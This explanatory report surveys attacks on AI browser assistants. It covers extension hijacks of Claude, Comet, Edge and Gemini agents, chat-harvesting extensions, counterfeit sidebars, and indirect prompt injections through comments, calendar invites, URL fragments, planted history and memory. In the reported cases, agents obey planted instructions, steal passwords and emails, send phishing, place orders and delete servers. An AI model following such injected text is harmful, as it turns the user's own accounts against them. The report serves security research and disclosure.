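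An attacker who can start a task may also be unable to read its result. According to The Hacker News, Manifold's demonstration triggered a task from the claude.ai page. LayerX had found earlier that a script on that page can't see into Claude's side panel, where the answer appears. To steal the emails, an attacker limited to fixed tasks would need another weakness, such as hostile text in an email that Claude reads. The flaw still matters because it lets the attacker decide when private data enters the model's context.

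Manifold found a second problem in how the side panel starts. Under certain conditions, the panel opened in the mode that skips approvals and showed a warning only once the session was running. When The Hacker News checked, only Claude's own extension could create those conditions, so an attacker would first have needed another flaw. Techlicious reports that independent researchers dispute this. LayerX described a way to abuse the panel's start-up in version 1.0.70, but The Hacker News examined version 1.0.80, so both accounts could be correct.

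Techlicious reports that Manifold sent Anthropic both findings in May and that Anthropic reviewed and closed them within a day. Anthropic said that an internal report already covered the forged click and that nothing outside its own systems could reach the start-up problem. Only the second reason disputes the risk. The Hacker News unpacked version 1.0.80, released on 7 July, and confirmed that both mechanisms were still there. It found no patch as of 14 July. Few findings in this area have had an independent check like this.

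Anthropic has since made automatic approval the default. If the forged click still works, users on the default setting now depend on Anthropic's screening of actions for protection, instead of an approval box that appears every time.

### BragJack in five products

In September 2026 Forever Security published BragJack, which applied one idea to five products built on Chromium, the open-source browser code behind Chrome. Weizman's extension needed only two common permissions, to change web pages and to alter the browser's network traffic. It used them to put code in a page that the assistant trusted and send the assistant commands from there. The trusted page and the weakness differed by product.

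The Chrome flaw was the one in the Gemini panel that Google had fixed in January. In Comet, the built-in agent accepted orders from several Perplexity addresses, including a test site with weaker protection than the main site, according to *Вредоносное расширение может перехватить контроль над ИИ-помощниками в Chromium-браузерах* (2026), a report in the Russian computer-security magazine Хакер. As in ShadowPrompt, the vendor had trusted one of its own addresses without securing it as carefully as the rest. In Weizman's demonstration, the hijacked Comet agent opened a test account's mailbox, summarised the last five emails and sent the summary to another address.

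Microsoft had divided its agent in Edge into a Think mode and a Do mode, and only Do mode could act. Weizman found a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the timing of two events. The separation held while the agent stayed in one mode, but a request that arrived while it was changing modes could run as an action. According to Ankura, the extension reached Claude in Chrome through a marketing page that could pass prompts to the side panel. A variant of the same technique also worked against Opera Neon, an AI browser from the Norwegian company Opera.

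The Hacker News reproduced Forever Security's list of what each attack achieved:

| Product | Local files | Camera, microphone | Control of agent | Browser profile | Browsing history | Screenshots | Click needed | CVE number | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | CVE-2026-0628 | $7,000 |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | None | $7,000 |
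| Edge | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | CVE-2026-55945 | $5,000 |
| Opera Neon | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | None | $900 |
| Claude in Chrome | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | None | $600 |

Control of the agent is the only capability listed for Edge, Opera Neon and Claude, but an agent can use every account the user is signed in to. Clubic's *Une simple extension peut détourner votre IA et voler vos données* reports that the attacks on Opera Neon and Claude could leak emails and whatever else the agent displayed. Chrome probably has a "No" for control of the agent because Unit 42 reported that flaw in October 2025, about three months before Google launched auto browse.

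Forever Security considered Comet the worst case. Perplexity had built the whole browser around its agent and given the agent broad powers, so the attacker gained access to files and browsing history as well as control of the agent.

Reports disagree on whether the user has to click anything. The Hacker News says the extension could reach each assistant "with a single click", but its table lists all five attacks as needing no clicks. Clubic and Ankura also say that the user does not have to do anything once the extension is installed. For Chrome, Unit 42 specifies that the user only had to open Gemini by clicking its button. Some writers might not count this as a click, since people who use Gemini press the button anyway. Users who click the button are not consenting to the attack, but if an attack requires that click, people who never open the assistant are safe from it.

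The evidence is also stronger for some flaws than for others. Google and Microsoft fixed their flaws, and both have CVE numbers. Microsoft fixed its flaw on 2 July in Edge version 150.0.4078.48, and the flaw's severity score is 4.2, less than half that of the Chrome flaw. The Hacker News points out that the findings on Comet, Opera Neon and Claude rest on Forever Security's own account. The firm also says that Perplexity, Opera and Anthropic all paid bounties for the reports, which, if true, suggests that they accepted them. The bounties it lists add up to $20,500, though it spoke of about $20,000.

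It is also unclear whether the flaws in these three products have been fixed. Ankura writes that the vendors have patched them, and Clubic's article on the bounties describes all five as corrected. Neither gives a version number for Comet, Opera Neon or Claude, or quotes a statement from Perplexity, Opera or Anthropic. Clubic's other article lists only the Chrome and Edge flaws as fixed. A flaw without a CVE number may still have been fixed, because a vendor can repair its own website or service without requesting one. Without a CVE number, though, users of these products have no version number to check against.

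### What a malicious extension gains

BragJack, ClaudeBleed and the forged clicks all require the attacker's extension to be in the browser already. Unit 42 acknowledges that security researchers have often found such attacks uninteresting, because a malicious extension can harm the user with or without an AI assistant. Weizman also calls an extension that reads sensitive pages and acts through the user's sessions a serious compromise in its own right.

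How much a malicious extension gains by controlling the assistant depends on what the extension could already do. An extension with permission for every website can read the user's webmail directly, so controlling an agent that opens the same webmail gives it little more than some concealment. Хакер notes that the vendor's own AI component carries out the actions, which may make the attack harder for security software to detect.

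An extension that can run only on claude.ai gains far more. On its own it could read and change the user's chats, but by commanding Claude it reached Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub in LayerX's tests. A user who reviewed its permissions would see nothing about email, and LayerX says an extension with so few permissions would probably pass an extension store's review. An extension also gains a lot when the assistant can do things that no extension is allowed to do, as when the Gemini panel opened local files and turned on the camera.

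All of these attacks except ShadowPrompt require the user to have installed the attacker's extension, so ShadowPrompt was the easiest to deliver to strangers. The requirement is a weaker barrier than it seems, because criminals can buy or hijack an extension that the user has already accepted. Every demonstration here comes from researchers, and neither The Hacker News nor Хакер knew of any real attack that used BragJack.

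### From the browser to the desktop

The same misplaced trust has since created risks outside the browser. Claude Dispatch let users send work from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, whose agent can run commands on the user's computer. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape*, published on 4 November 2026, showed that an extension able to control claude.ai could use Dispatch to give that agent orders. In his demonstration, the agent installed a package that opened the calculator, which harmlessly proved that an attacker could run programs.

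Claude hesitated over the unfamiliar package but went ahead after further messages in the user's name. *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that an extension could also approve prompts itself, so the approval steps did not protect the user. The extension never exceeded its browser permissions. The commands could even run on a different computer if it was signed in to the same Claude account. In Weizman's example, an employee uses a personal Claude account on a work laptop and has a malicious extension on a home computer.

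The flaw came from assuming that a signed-in web session proves the user authorised a command on their machine. Weizman reported it on 14 May 2026 and writes that Anthropic acknowledged the report as valid. Lyons reported in *Anthropic won't fix a Claude Dispatch flaw* that the company had done nothing since then to fix it. Anthropic chose to retire Dispatch and aimed to do so by the end of October, but Weizman's post of 4 November described the retirement as still under way.

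Retiring the feature removes this particular route. Weizman says the same attack works on Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork, which also let a web session direct an agent on the user's machine, but he is saving the details for a later post. Until he or someone else publishes them, that claim has less evidence than the Dispatch finding. Forever Security has also studied the browsers inside coding assistants, where a hostile page or file could reach the developer's computer. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) listed the flaws in Codex and VS Code as unfixed on 29 October.

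## Extensions that read, alter or imitate the chat

An extension can access a person's conversations with an AI model without taking over a privileged assistant. When someone uses ChatGPT or Claude in an ordinary tab, an extension whose content script runs on that page can read both the prompt box and the answers. The script can also write in the prompt box and submit the text, which then reaches the company's servers from the user's signed-in session like any other message. The same-origin policy doesn't prevent this, because the user has given the extension access to the page.

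### Man-in-the-Prompt

LayerX named this weakness Man-in-the-Prompt in July 2025. It reported that ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and DeepSeek were all susceptible, and published demonstrations for ChatGPT and for Gemini in Google Workspace, Google's office suite.

In the ChatGPT demonstration, the extension received a question from a server the researchers controlled. It opened ChatGPT in a background tab, asked the question, sent the answer to an outside log and deleted the chat, so the user would have found no trace in the chat history. How much an attacker could learn this way depends on what ChatGPT can access in that account, such as earlier conversations or connected services.

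The Gemini demonstration reached more data, through the Gemini panel that Google gives paying Workspace customers inside Gmail, Docs and other applications. This panel is separate from the one in Chrome that Unit 42 took over. It is part of the web page itself, so an extension can reach it with an ordinary content script. LayerX's extension could submit questions even when the user had closed the panel. Gemini answers from everything the user is allowed to open, including files that colleagues have shared, so the extension could request emails, contacts, meeting summaries or a list of the company's customers.

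An extension that can script the Gmail page can already read the mail displayed there. It can also reach documents in Google Drive through Gemini, and have Gemini summarise them instead of opening each one. Gemini is a confused deputy in this attack, as Claude was in ClaudeBleed.

LayerX also argues that the chatbots companies build for their own staff are the most exposed, because they hold confidential data and their makers tend to trust anyone inside the company network. It describes a hypothetical attack of this kind but does not demonstrate one.

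LayerX stresses that its extension needed no special permissions and concludes that practically any user with an extension is exposed. In the same post, LayerX specifies that the extension must have scripting access to the page. An extension can have this access without special permissions because Chrome extensions declare the sites where their content scripts run separately from their list of permissions. An extension with an empty permissions list can run on ChatGPT's site, but only if its developer has declared that site. Chrome warns the user about this access at installation. An extension that runs only on a shopping site can't use the attack.

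According to LayerX's own research, 99% of enterprise users have at least one extension and 53% have more than ten. These figures don't settle the matter either, because they come from a vendor of browser security and cover extensions of every kind, most of which may be harmless or unable to run on a chatbot's page. The title of LayerX's post warns that "Billions Could Be Affected", but the only figure of that size in the post is ChatGPT's estimated five billion visits a month, and one person can make many visits.

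### A chatbot flaw or expected behaviour?

LayerX reported its findings to Google, which decided they were not a software vulnerability, according to SecurityWeek's *Browser Extensions Pose Serious Threat to Gen-AI Tools Handling Sensitive Data*. LayerX agreed that the problem didn't call for a CVE number and described it as a general weakness, caused by how little privilege a program needs to interact with a chatbot. Both companies agree on what an extension can do, and they disagree mainly about how serious the problem is.

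There is a good case for Google's view, because a chatbot has to display its answers, and a script with permission to read the page can read whatever the page displays. Many people also want extensions that do this. LayerX itself names Prompt Archer, Prompt Manager and PromptFolder, which appear to be legitimate and read, store and write prompts for their users. A chatbot maker that locked out every extension would break these too. Unit 42 took the same position as Google on Gemini in an ordinary tab.

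This reasoning fits ChatGPT better than Gemini in Workspace. A user who lets an extension change Gmail has agreed to give it access to their mail, but the Gemini panel on that page can also answer questions about the user's documents. Google chose to put the panel where extensions running on the page can reach it. If the panel were in a separate frame with its own origin, an extension allowed to run only on Gmail could not reach it, but one with access to every site still could. LayerX does not report that Google made this change, and Google had concluded that there was no vulnerability to fix.

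### The counterfeit side panel

An extension can draw a copy of the browser's side panel on a web page, even if it can't control the real one. SquareX, another browser security vendor, demonstrated this in October 2025. In its *AI Sidebar Spoofing* attack, a malicious extension imitates the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser.

The copy sends the user's questions to a real model and shows the real answers, but changes part of the answer on subjects that the attacker has chosen in advance. The researchers used Gemini as the model, according to *AI sidebar spoofing*, Kaspersky's explanation of the research.

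SquareX gives three examples. In the first, a user asks how to sell cryptocurrency on the Binance exchange, and the panel gives sound instructions with a link to a fake login page. In the second, a user asks for a file-sharing service, and the panel recommends a site that requests full access to the user's Gmail and Google Drive. In the third, a user wants to install Homebrew, a tool for adding software to a Mac, and the panel gives the correct steps but replaces the installation command with one that lets the attacker control the computer.

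The attack works because users assume that anything that looks like the browser's assistant is the browser's assistant. The model has not misbehaved, and the real assistant may not be involved at all, so limits on it are of little use. OpenAI barred the Atlas agent from running code, for example, but SecurityWeek's *AI Sidebar Spoofing Puts ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet and Other Browsers* points out that such rules have little effect when the user follows the false instructions.

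SquareX says the attack also worked in its tests on Brave, Edge and Firefox. The evidence for Atlas is weaker, because SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the result came from early testing outside the research itself. The extension needs permission to access the sites where it draws the panel and to store data in the browser. Many extensions run on only a few sites, so Kaspersky is wrong to play down the first permission by claiming that every extension needs access to all sites. A hostile website could draw a false panel without an extension, but only on its own pages.

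SquareX told SecurityWeek that it had reported the attack to Perplexity and OpenAI. SecurityWeek's article includes no reply from either company. It considers such attacks hard to prevent completely because the victim has to install the extension, believe the panel and act on its advice. Kaspersky described the attack as "currently only theoretical".

### Urban VPN and eight million installations

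Unlike the altered answers, the copying of chats is something that researchers have found in extensions with millions of users. The largest case is Urban VPN Proxy, a free extension that promises to protect its users' privacy by hiding their internet address. In December 2025 Koi Security reported that the extension had been copying conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Perplexity, DeepSeek, Grok and Meta AI. (Koi gives the number of platforms as ten but lists these eight.)

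The extension began copying conversations on 9 July 2025, when the developer released version 5.5.0 with the copying switched on. Browsers installed the update automatically. The new code intercepted traffic between the chatbot's page and its servers, and sent the prompts, answers and times of the conversations to Urban VPN. It did so even when the VPN was disconnected, and users could stop it only by removing the extension.

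Koi found the same code in three more products from the publisher, and listed the users of each in the Chrome and Edge stores:

| Extension | Chrome users | Edge users |
|---|---|---|
| Urban VPN Proxy | 6,000,000 | 1,323,622 |
| 1ClickVPN Proxy | 600,000 | 36,459 |
| Urban Browser Guard | 40,000 | 12,624 |
| Urban Ad Blocker | 10,000 | 6,476 |

These add up to just over eight million installations. The total includes people who never opened a chatbot in that browser and counts twice anyone who installed two of the products.

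Urban VPN had disclosed some of the collection. Its updated setup screen mentioned "ChatAI communication" among the data it processed to protect the user, but people who had installed the extension before July never saw that screen. Its privacy policy stated that it shared browsing data with BiScience, an affiliated data broker, and disclosed AI prompts for marketing analytics. Koi's analysis of the code establishes what left the browser, but the evidence for what happened to the chats afterwards is the company's own policy. Malwarebytes' *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy* (2025) calls the case a grey area, in which a company technically discloses collection that most people would never knowingly accept.

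The extension also offered an "AI protection" feature that warned users before they sent personal details to a chatbot. According to Koi, the copying continued whether this feature was on or off.

All the listings except Urban Ad Blocker for Edge carried a "Featured" badge. Google says its staff review every extension before awarding the badge, and Koi concludes that the reviewers either missed the code or accepted it. They may instead have reviewed the extension before the July update, in which case the badge was based on an older version.

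All four products were gone from the Chrome store by 18 December 2025, according to The Hacker News' *Featured Chrome Browser Extension* (2025). Google had removed Urban VPN's badges a day earlier, but Koi researcher Idan Dardikman could not tell whether Google or the developer had withdrawn the extensions. Microsoft said it was investigating and removed the badges in its own store. The Edge versions were gone by 23 December.

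### False AI sidebars in the Chrome store

Later that month, OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* described two extensions that had copied a legitimate AI sidebar from the company AITOPIA. One had more than 600,000 users and a "Featured" badge, and the other had more than 300,000. Both provided a working chat panel, but they also collected users' conversations on the ChatGPT and DeepSeek websites and the address of every open tab, and sent them to the operators' server every 30 minutes.

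Like SquareX's counterfeit, these extensions hid the attack behind a working panel. However, they imitated another company's extension rather than the browser's built-in assistant, and OX found them copying conversations rather than changing answers.

The extensions asked for consent to collect "anonymous, non-identifiable analytics data" and, according to OX, started copying chats once the user agreed. The 900,000 in OX's title is therefore the number of installations, not the number of people whose chats the operators took. But Microsoft's Defender security team, which investigated the same extensions, found in March 2026 that updates switched collection back on for people who had declined it.

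Microsoft's own telemetry showed activity from the extensions in more than 20,000 tenants (accounts of organisations that use its services). This supports OX's finding that the extensions were widespread, but it doesn't show how many employees or conversations were involved. Microsoft took its figure of about 900,000 installations from earlier reporting, so it is not an independent count.

Microsoft also observed agentic browsers downloading the extensions without the user's explicit approval. It attributes this to the extensions' convincing names and descriptions, but doesn't name the browsers or say how often it happened. If other researchers confirm this, the usual requirement that the user install the attacker's extension would offer less protection, because an assistant could itself add an extension that reads the user's chats.

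OX reported both extensions to Google on 29 December 2025, and Google replied the next day that it was reviewing them. Both were still available in early January, when The Hacker News' *Two Chrome Extensions Caught Stealing ChatGPT and DeepSeek Chats from 900,000 Users* (2026) appeared, though the larger one had lost its badge. Google had removed both by 9 January, according to Mynavi News' *Google Chromeの人気拡張機能がChatGPTとDeepSeekの会話を盗む、注意を* (2026). Mynavi News warned that people who already had the extensions still needed to uninstall them by hand. OX found that uninstalling either extension opened the store page of the other.

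### Collection with the user's agreement

Some well-known companies collect chats in much the same way. The security firm Secure Annex, which calls the practice "prompt poaching", found it in the extensions of the web-traffic analysis company Similarweb and in StayFocusd, a product of the analytics company Sensor Tower. The Similarweb extensions had about 1 million users and StayFocusd had about 600,000.

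According to The Hacker News, Similarweb introduced the data collection in May 2025. From 1 January 2026, its extension showed users a full set of terms that mentioned the collection. The company's privacy policy covers prompts, answers and uploaded files, and the company concedes there that it may collect some sensitive data inadvertently. John Tuckner of Secure Annex said it was unclear whether this broke Google's rules, which require an extension to have a single purpose.

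Similarweb and Urban VPN both intercepted the page's network traffic, so a scanner that checks only how an extension collects data could not tell them apart. Whether the collection is legitimate depends on what the company tells users and whether they can refuse it.

### How often it happens

Researchers kept finding new cases in 2026. In March, DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) described an extension called ChatGPT Ad Blocker that copied users' ChatGPT conversations to a private Discord channel. In June, the group MalExt Sentry disclosed a campaign it named PromptSnatcher, in which two ad blockers recorded the chats of nearly 90,000 users, according to Notebookcheck's *Malicious ad-blocker extensions caught secretly reading users' AI chats*. Both also blocked advertisements, as Daily Security Review's *PromptSnatcher Extensions Stole AI Chats From 90,000 Users* notes, so users had little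 reason to suspect them. 24 Канал's *Шпион в браузере* (2026) reported in July on Prompt Optimizer – SecondBrain, an extension with about 100,000 users that promised better results from AI tools and collected chats from nine platforms.

Expel's *On the radar* mentions several dozen incidents with such extensions in one month. These come from the security company's own caseload, so they can't be used to estimate the rate among browser users in general.

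The broadest count is of extensions that collect browsing history rather than chats. For *Spying Chrome Extensions*, qcontinuum's researchers ran Chrome extensions automatically, visited addresses of different lengths and checked whether outgoing traffic grew with address length. They flagged 287 extensions that sent out browsing history, with about 37.4 million installations in total. They equate this to roughly 1% of Chrome users, but the true share would be smaller if many people had installed more than one of the extensions.

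## Hostile page content acting through the user's logged-in accounts

Most attacks through extensions require the victim to install something, but an indirect prompt injection only requires an attacker to put text where a browser assistant will read it, such as in a comment, an email or a calendar invitation. The assistant then reads that text while carrying out an ordinary request from the user, and how much harm the attack can do depends on which accounts the user is signed in to.

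### From a Reddit comment to the user's email

In August 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, disclosed an attack of this kind on Perplexity's Comet. They hid instructions in a Reddit comment behind a spoiler tag, which conceals text until the reader clicks it. According to SlashGear's *AI Browsers Face A New Kind Of Attack*, a user only had to ask Comet to summarise the page. The assistant then followed the instructions, opened the user's email and passed messages to the attacker.

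In this attack, Comet reads the comment along with the rest of the page, the model treats it as part of the user's request, and the browser carries out the resulting tool calls in the user's logged-in sessions. The mail service treats any action from a signed-in browser as authorized by the account's owner. Trail of Bits later used the same method to reach signed-in services in the browsers it tested.

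A Brave researcher writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that the team made several more disclosures, including attacks through text hidden in screenshots, to show that Comet was not an isolated case. He adds that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations when it released Atlas.

Cato Networks, a network-security firm, found an attack that doesn't require the attacker to write anything on the page. A web address can end in a hash sign followed by more text, which browsers normally use to jump to a particular place on a page. The browser doesn't send this text to the website's server, but an assistant given the full address receives it. An attacker can therefore add instructions to a link to a reputable site, and the site's owner can't see or filter them.

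Cato called the technique HashJack. In its test, assistants gave wrong medicine doses while the user was on a trusted pharmaceutical site. SlashGear lists Comet, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot as susceptible. Cato's test changed the assistants' answers without using any of the user's accounts, so it covers only the first two stages.

### Intent collision

Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, has tested what planted text can make an assistant do. It calls these attacks PleaseFix, after ClickFix, a scam that uses a fake error message to persuade someone to paste a harmful command into their own computer. In PleaseFix, the attacker persuades the assistant instead of the person. Zenity published two attacks on Comet on 3 March 2026 and presented a larger set covering five products at the Black Hat security conference in August.

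The first attack on Comet began with a calendar invitation to a job interview. The visible part looked normal, but there were instructions further down in the description, where few people would scroll. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, the assistant went to a website the researchers controlled and from there to the folders on the user's computer. It opened a file of dummy passwords and sent the contents out in a web address. Zenity calls this a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to click on anything malicious, though they do have to ask Comet to handle the invitation.

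Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* post on local files explains the attack as an intent collision, in which the assistant merges the user's harmless request and the attacker's instructions into a single plan and can't reliably tell them apart. The invitation presented opening links and files as part of accepting the meeting, rather than openly telling Comet to steal a file, so Comet could treat the theft as another step in the user's task. A rule that puts the user's instructions before the page's, like the one Google gives Gemini, is hard to apply when the two don't appear to conflict.

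The researchers used two Google accounts, one for the attacker and one for the victim. They sent invitations from the attacker's account to the victim's and revised the text whenever Comet's safeguards stopped it. A real attacker could test as many drafts as necessary this way and send the victim only the finished version. Zenity writes that such an invitation can work reliably with many different requests, but gives no attack success rate.

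In one version of the attack, Comet detected the problem but displayed a warning only after the data had left the computer. In another version, which ran entirely in the background, it displayed no warning. Zenity concludes from this that Comet had no safe way to stop a task once it had begun.

### Two failed fixes for local files

Zenity reported the file attack on 22 October 2025. Perplexity reproduced it, rated it critical and released a fix on 23 January 2026. The fix was a rule in the browser's code that stopped the agent from opening local files, regardless of the model's output. Users could still open the files themselves.

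Four days later, Zenity confirmed that the original attack no longer worked but found that Comet could still reach the files if the address was written differently. Perplexity released another patch on 11 February, and Zenity confirmed it on 13 February. Zenity's later overview, *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, reports that its researchers got past the block a second time with another small change to the address. The overview doesn't date this bypass, but it probably came after the February confirmation. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy*, a report from the August conference, describes Comet's access to local files as fixed.

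The original flaw came from assuming that the agent would open local files only when the user wanted it to. Perplexity was right to stop relying on the model's judgement, and Zenity Labs praised it for that. But Perplexity seems to have assumed that its new rule could recognise every local file from how the address was written. A rule in code is predictable, so it misses the same exception every time. Checking what the browser is about to open, however the address is written, would be harder to get around.

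A thorough test of Comet alone could have found this attack, because Comet could read the invitation, open the files and send out the data by itself. Zenity's other attack from March needed a second product.

### Comet and the unlocked password manager

In September 2025, Perplexity announced a partnership with the password manager 1Password. Comet users could install 1Password's extension, which makes it easier to sign in to websites.

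To open a 1Password account on a new device, a person needs both the account password and a Secret Key, a code generated on the user's own device, so a stolen password is not enough. But once the 1Password browser extension is unlocked, it also signs the user in to 1Password's website automatically. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* post on 1Password describes a configuration in which the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default. This is convenient and fairly safe if only the owner uses the browser.

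Zenity again planted instructions in a calendar invitation. Comet opened the vault on 1Password's website, revealed a stored password and sent it to the researchers in a web address. Hiding logins from the model while they are filled in wouldn't prevent this, because the website displays stored passwords to anyone who is signed in. In a longer version, Comet changed the account password and collected the user's email address and Secret Key, so the attacker could take over the entire vault. Comet then returned a harmless message about the meeting.

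Multi-factor authentication, which requires another proof of identity such as a code from a phone, would have stopped the attacker from signing in to the stolen account, but not Comet from reading out passwords in the session that was already open.

This attack path crosses components. The extension is supposed to sign its owner in, so a test of 1Password alone would show it working correctly. Without the extension, Comet would normally have reached a login page and lacked the secrets to continue. The attack succeeded because 1Password treated every action in the unlocked browser as the owner's, while Comet was following instructions in a stranger's invitation.

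1Password concluded on 24 November 2025 that the behaviour was not a vulnerability in its product. Zenity (2026), in its press release of 3 March, says 1Password attributed the root cause to the way Comet carries out tasks. 1Password still published an advisory on 30 January 2026 and gave users two new protections. Users could turn off automatic sign-in to the website and make the extension ask, in a pop-up the agent can't see, before it filled in a password.

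On 13 February, Perplexity improved its detection of prompt injections, made the agent ask for confirmation more often and let users block the agent from chosen websites. Zenity Labs considers the block the strongest of these measures because it works regardless of what the model does and would have prevented the whole attack. However, users had to add each site themselves, and they had to turn on 1Password's new protections, which were off by default.

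According to the press release, Perplexity had addressed the underlying problem before publication. That claim fits the file attack better than this one. Zenity warns in its own technical post that people who use such browsers with 1Password's default settings are still exposed.

### The wider set of August 2026

Zenity found more than 20 security issues in the five products, according to Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*, which relays an article in *WIRED*. The main results below come from Zenity's overview and press reports of the conference:

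| Product | Entry points | Outcomes | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | Email | Stolen Gmail messages, shared Google Drive, takeover of Slack, X and Claude accounts | Classed as "informative", unpatched at publication |
| Comet | Calendar invitation | Stolen files and passwords, control of the computer | File access blocked, optional protections for passwords |
| ChatGPT Atlas | Comment on X, planted history | Messages to WhatsApp contacts, Amazon order, access to private code | Risk acknowledged, general protections strengthened |
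| Gemini in Chrome | Planted history, among others | Deleted cloud servers, control of the computer | All reported flaws patched |
| Copilot in Edge | Calendar invitation, planted history | Damaged database, leaked browsing history | Not all reported flaws patched |

SC Media reports that Google was the only one of the five companies to patch everything and that Google paid a $1,000 bounty. The other companies replied that they could not reproduce some of the flaws, did not consider them worth fixing or already knew about them. SC Media does not say which company gave which answer.

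SC Media also considers Gemini in Chrome the only product that came out well. The researchers could not make it interfere with the user's local files and struggled to make it visit a malicious address. Zenity itself called Atlas the most hardened browser it had tested. These judgements have different grounds, since Atlas had stricter limits from the start and Google made more thorough fixes. Neither judgement comes with attack success rates that would allow a proper ranking.

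LayerX had reported a similar weakness in June 2026, after its BioShocking test tricked several AI browsers, including Atlas and Comet, into leaking credentials (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*).

### Claude and the codes in the mailbox

In the attack on Claude in Chrome, the user asked for a summary of recent emails, one of which contained invisible instructions. Claude's extension has a tool that runs code in whatever page is open. Zenity used this tool to run its own code in Gmail. The same-origin policy gave no protection because the browser treated the code as part of Gmail's page.

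Taking over other accounts depended on the same mailbox. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes how the attacker could start a sign-in or password reset at Slack or X and have Claude watch Gmail for the verification code. Those services send the code to check that whoever requests access controls the mailbox, so an assistant that reads the mailbox for an attacker defeats the check, even for accounts that were not open in the browser.

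Zenity says the attack worked even when Claude was set to ask before acting. It reported its findings to Anthropic in December 2025 and January 2026, and Anthropic classed them as "informative", a label companies use for reports they don't think require a fix. SecurityWeek described the findings as still unpatched in August.

### Atlas and Amazon's shopping assistant

OpenAI had not given the Atlas agent access to files or services on the user's computer. It had also added classifier models to flag content or actions that looked dangerous, and it required confirmation for sensitive actions. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* describes two attacks that succeeded despite these safeguards. Both started with a comment under a popular post on X. When the user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in the thread, the comment directed the agent to a website the researchers had built.

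In one attack, Atlas opened the user's WhatsApp account and sent a phishing message to every contact. It had marked WhatsApp as a sensitive site but kept sending messages. Zenity says most of Atlas's protections depended on a model's judgement of what the user wanted, which an intent collision misleads. According to Gulf News, Atlas asked recipients in the message to sign up for the newsletter too, so the attack could spread through contacts who gave that task to their own assistants.

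In the other attack, Atlas put a tablet in the user's Amazon cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. It stopped at the final purchase button because OpenAI had blocked that click in code. Zenity spent a couple of days trying to get past the block but failed.

Amazon's website has an AI shopping assistant, Rufus, which can place an order from the cart. Atlas asked Rufus to complete the purchase, and Rufus placed the order with the victim's card. The researchers didn't need to manipulate Rufus, because it treated the request as coming from the customer. SC Media writes that Atlas persuaded Rufus to swap a cheap item for an Xbox, but in Zenity's own account, Rufus ordered the tablet and wrongly described it as an Xbox.

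OpenAI blocked Atlas from pressing the purchase button, assuming that it had no other way to complete a purchase. Amazon assumed that anyone who wrote to Rufus from a signed-in account was the customer. Without Rufus, the attack would have filled the cart and changed the address but not completed the purchase. A test of Atlas on a shop with no assistant would therefore have shown the block working.

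It is less clear who should fix this path. OpenAI could forbid its agents from asking Rufus to make purchases, but other shops may have similar assistants. Amazon could require customers to confirm each order outside the chat, in a way a browser agent can't imitate. Zenity Labs lists a report to OpenAI on 11 January 2026 but doesn't mention one to Amazon.

OpenAI replied on 17 February that prompt injection posed "meaningful risks" for agents and that it was working to make them more resistant. Zenity says there is no patch for these two attacks. Gulf News quoted OpenAI as saying it had strengthened Atlas's protections earlier in the year and extended them to other browsing features. That extension matters more now that Atlas is gone.

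### Services on the user's own computer

Software developers often run tools on their own computers and operate them through the browser at localhost, the name a computer uses for itself. Many of these tools require little or no proof of identity, on the assumption that only the person at the computer can open them. A browser assistant can also open them, even when the text directing it comes from a hostile page.

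Zenity reports that Comet opened localhost pages freely. Gemini in Chrome and Copilot in Edge tried to prevent it, but the researchers quickly got around both blocks. What they could do next depended on the tools they found:

- On Comet, they gained control of the computer through Ollama, a program for running AI models locally, and Open WebUI, a chat interface for such models.
- On Gemini, they gained similar control through a Jupyter notebook, which runs code that the user enters in a web page.
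- On Edge, they corrupted an entire database through pgAdmin, a program for managing databases.

These attacks need both the assistant and a suitable running tool, so people who don't use such tools are not exposed to this path. Developers may be exposed even if they never visit a suspicious site. The tools worked as intended, since a Jupyter notebook is supposed to run code.

OpenAI had closed this path in Atlas by blocking the agent's access to localhost. That also prevents the agent from helping developers test a website on their own machines, which may be why other companies chose weaker limits. There is less evidence for these attacks than for the 1Password case. Zenity's overview covers them in one paragraph and gives no product versions or dates. It says that Zenity informed Perplexity, Google and Microsoft. If SC Media is right that Google patched every reported flaw, Google should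 have patched this one too.

### Planted history and corrupted memory

Closing the hostile page doesn't always end the attack, because the assistant may later read data the page has changed. Trail of Bits showed that an assistant's visits could pollute the user's browsing history, and Zenity found that false history could in turn control the assistant.

In an attack that Zenity calls HistoryFixing, a website uses a 16-year-old browser feature to add false entries to the browsing history after a single click by the user or the assistant. When the assistant later reads the history to learn about the user, it treats these entries as pages the user chose to visit. According to Zenity, the entries remain until the user manually clears the history.

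Zenity reports that planted history entries led Gemini to delete live servers in the user's Amazon Web Services account, Edge's assistant to leak the user's entire browsing history, and Atlas's agent to give the attacker access to a private GitHub repository. Notebookcheck attributes the server deletion to the localhost attack, but Zenity lists it under planted history. SC Media reports that all five products were vulnerable to planted history.

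Some assistants keep a memory, which is a set of notes about the user that they consult in later conversations. In October 2025, LayerX reported that attackers could exploit a flaw affecting Atlas to plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory and use them to run harmful code (Underhill, 2025, *LayerX Exposes Critical Flaw in OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas Browser*). Zenity's abstract for a talk at the security conference LABScon also lists memory, Google Drive files and browsing history as places where an attack can persist.

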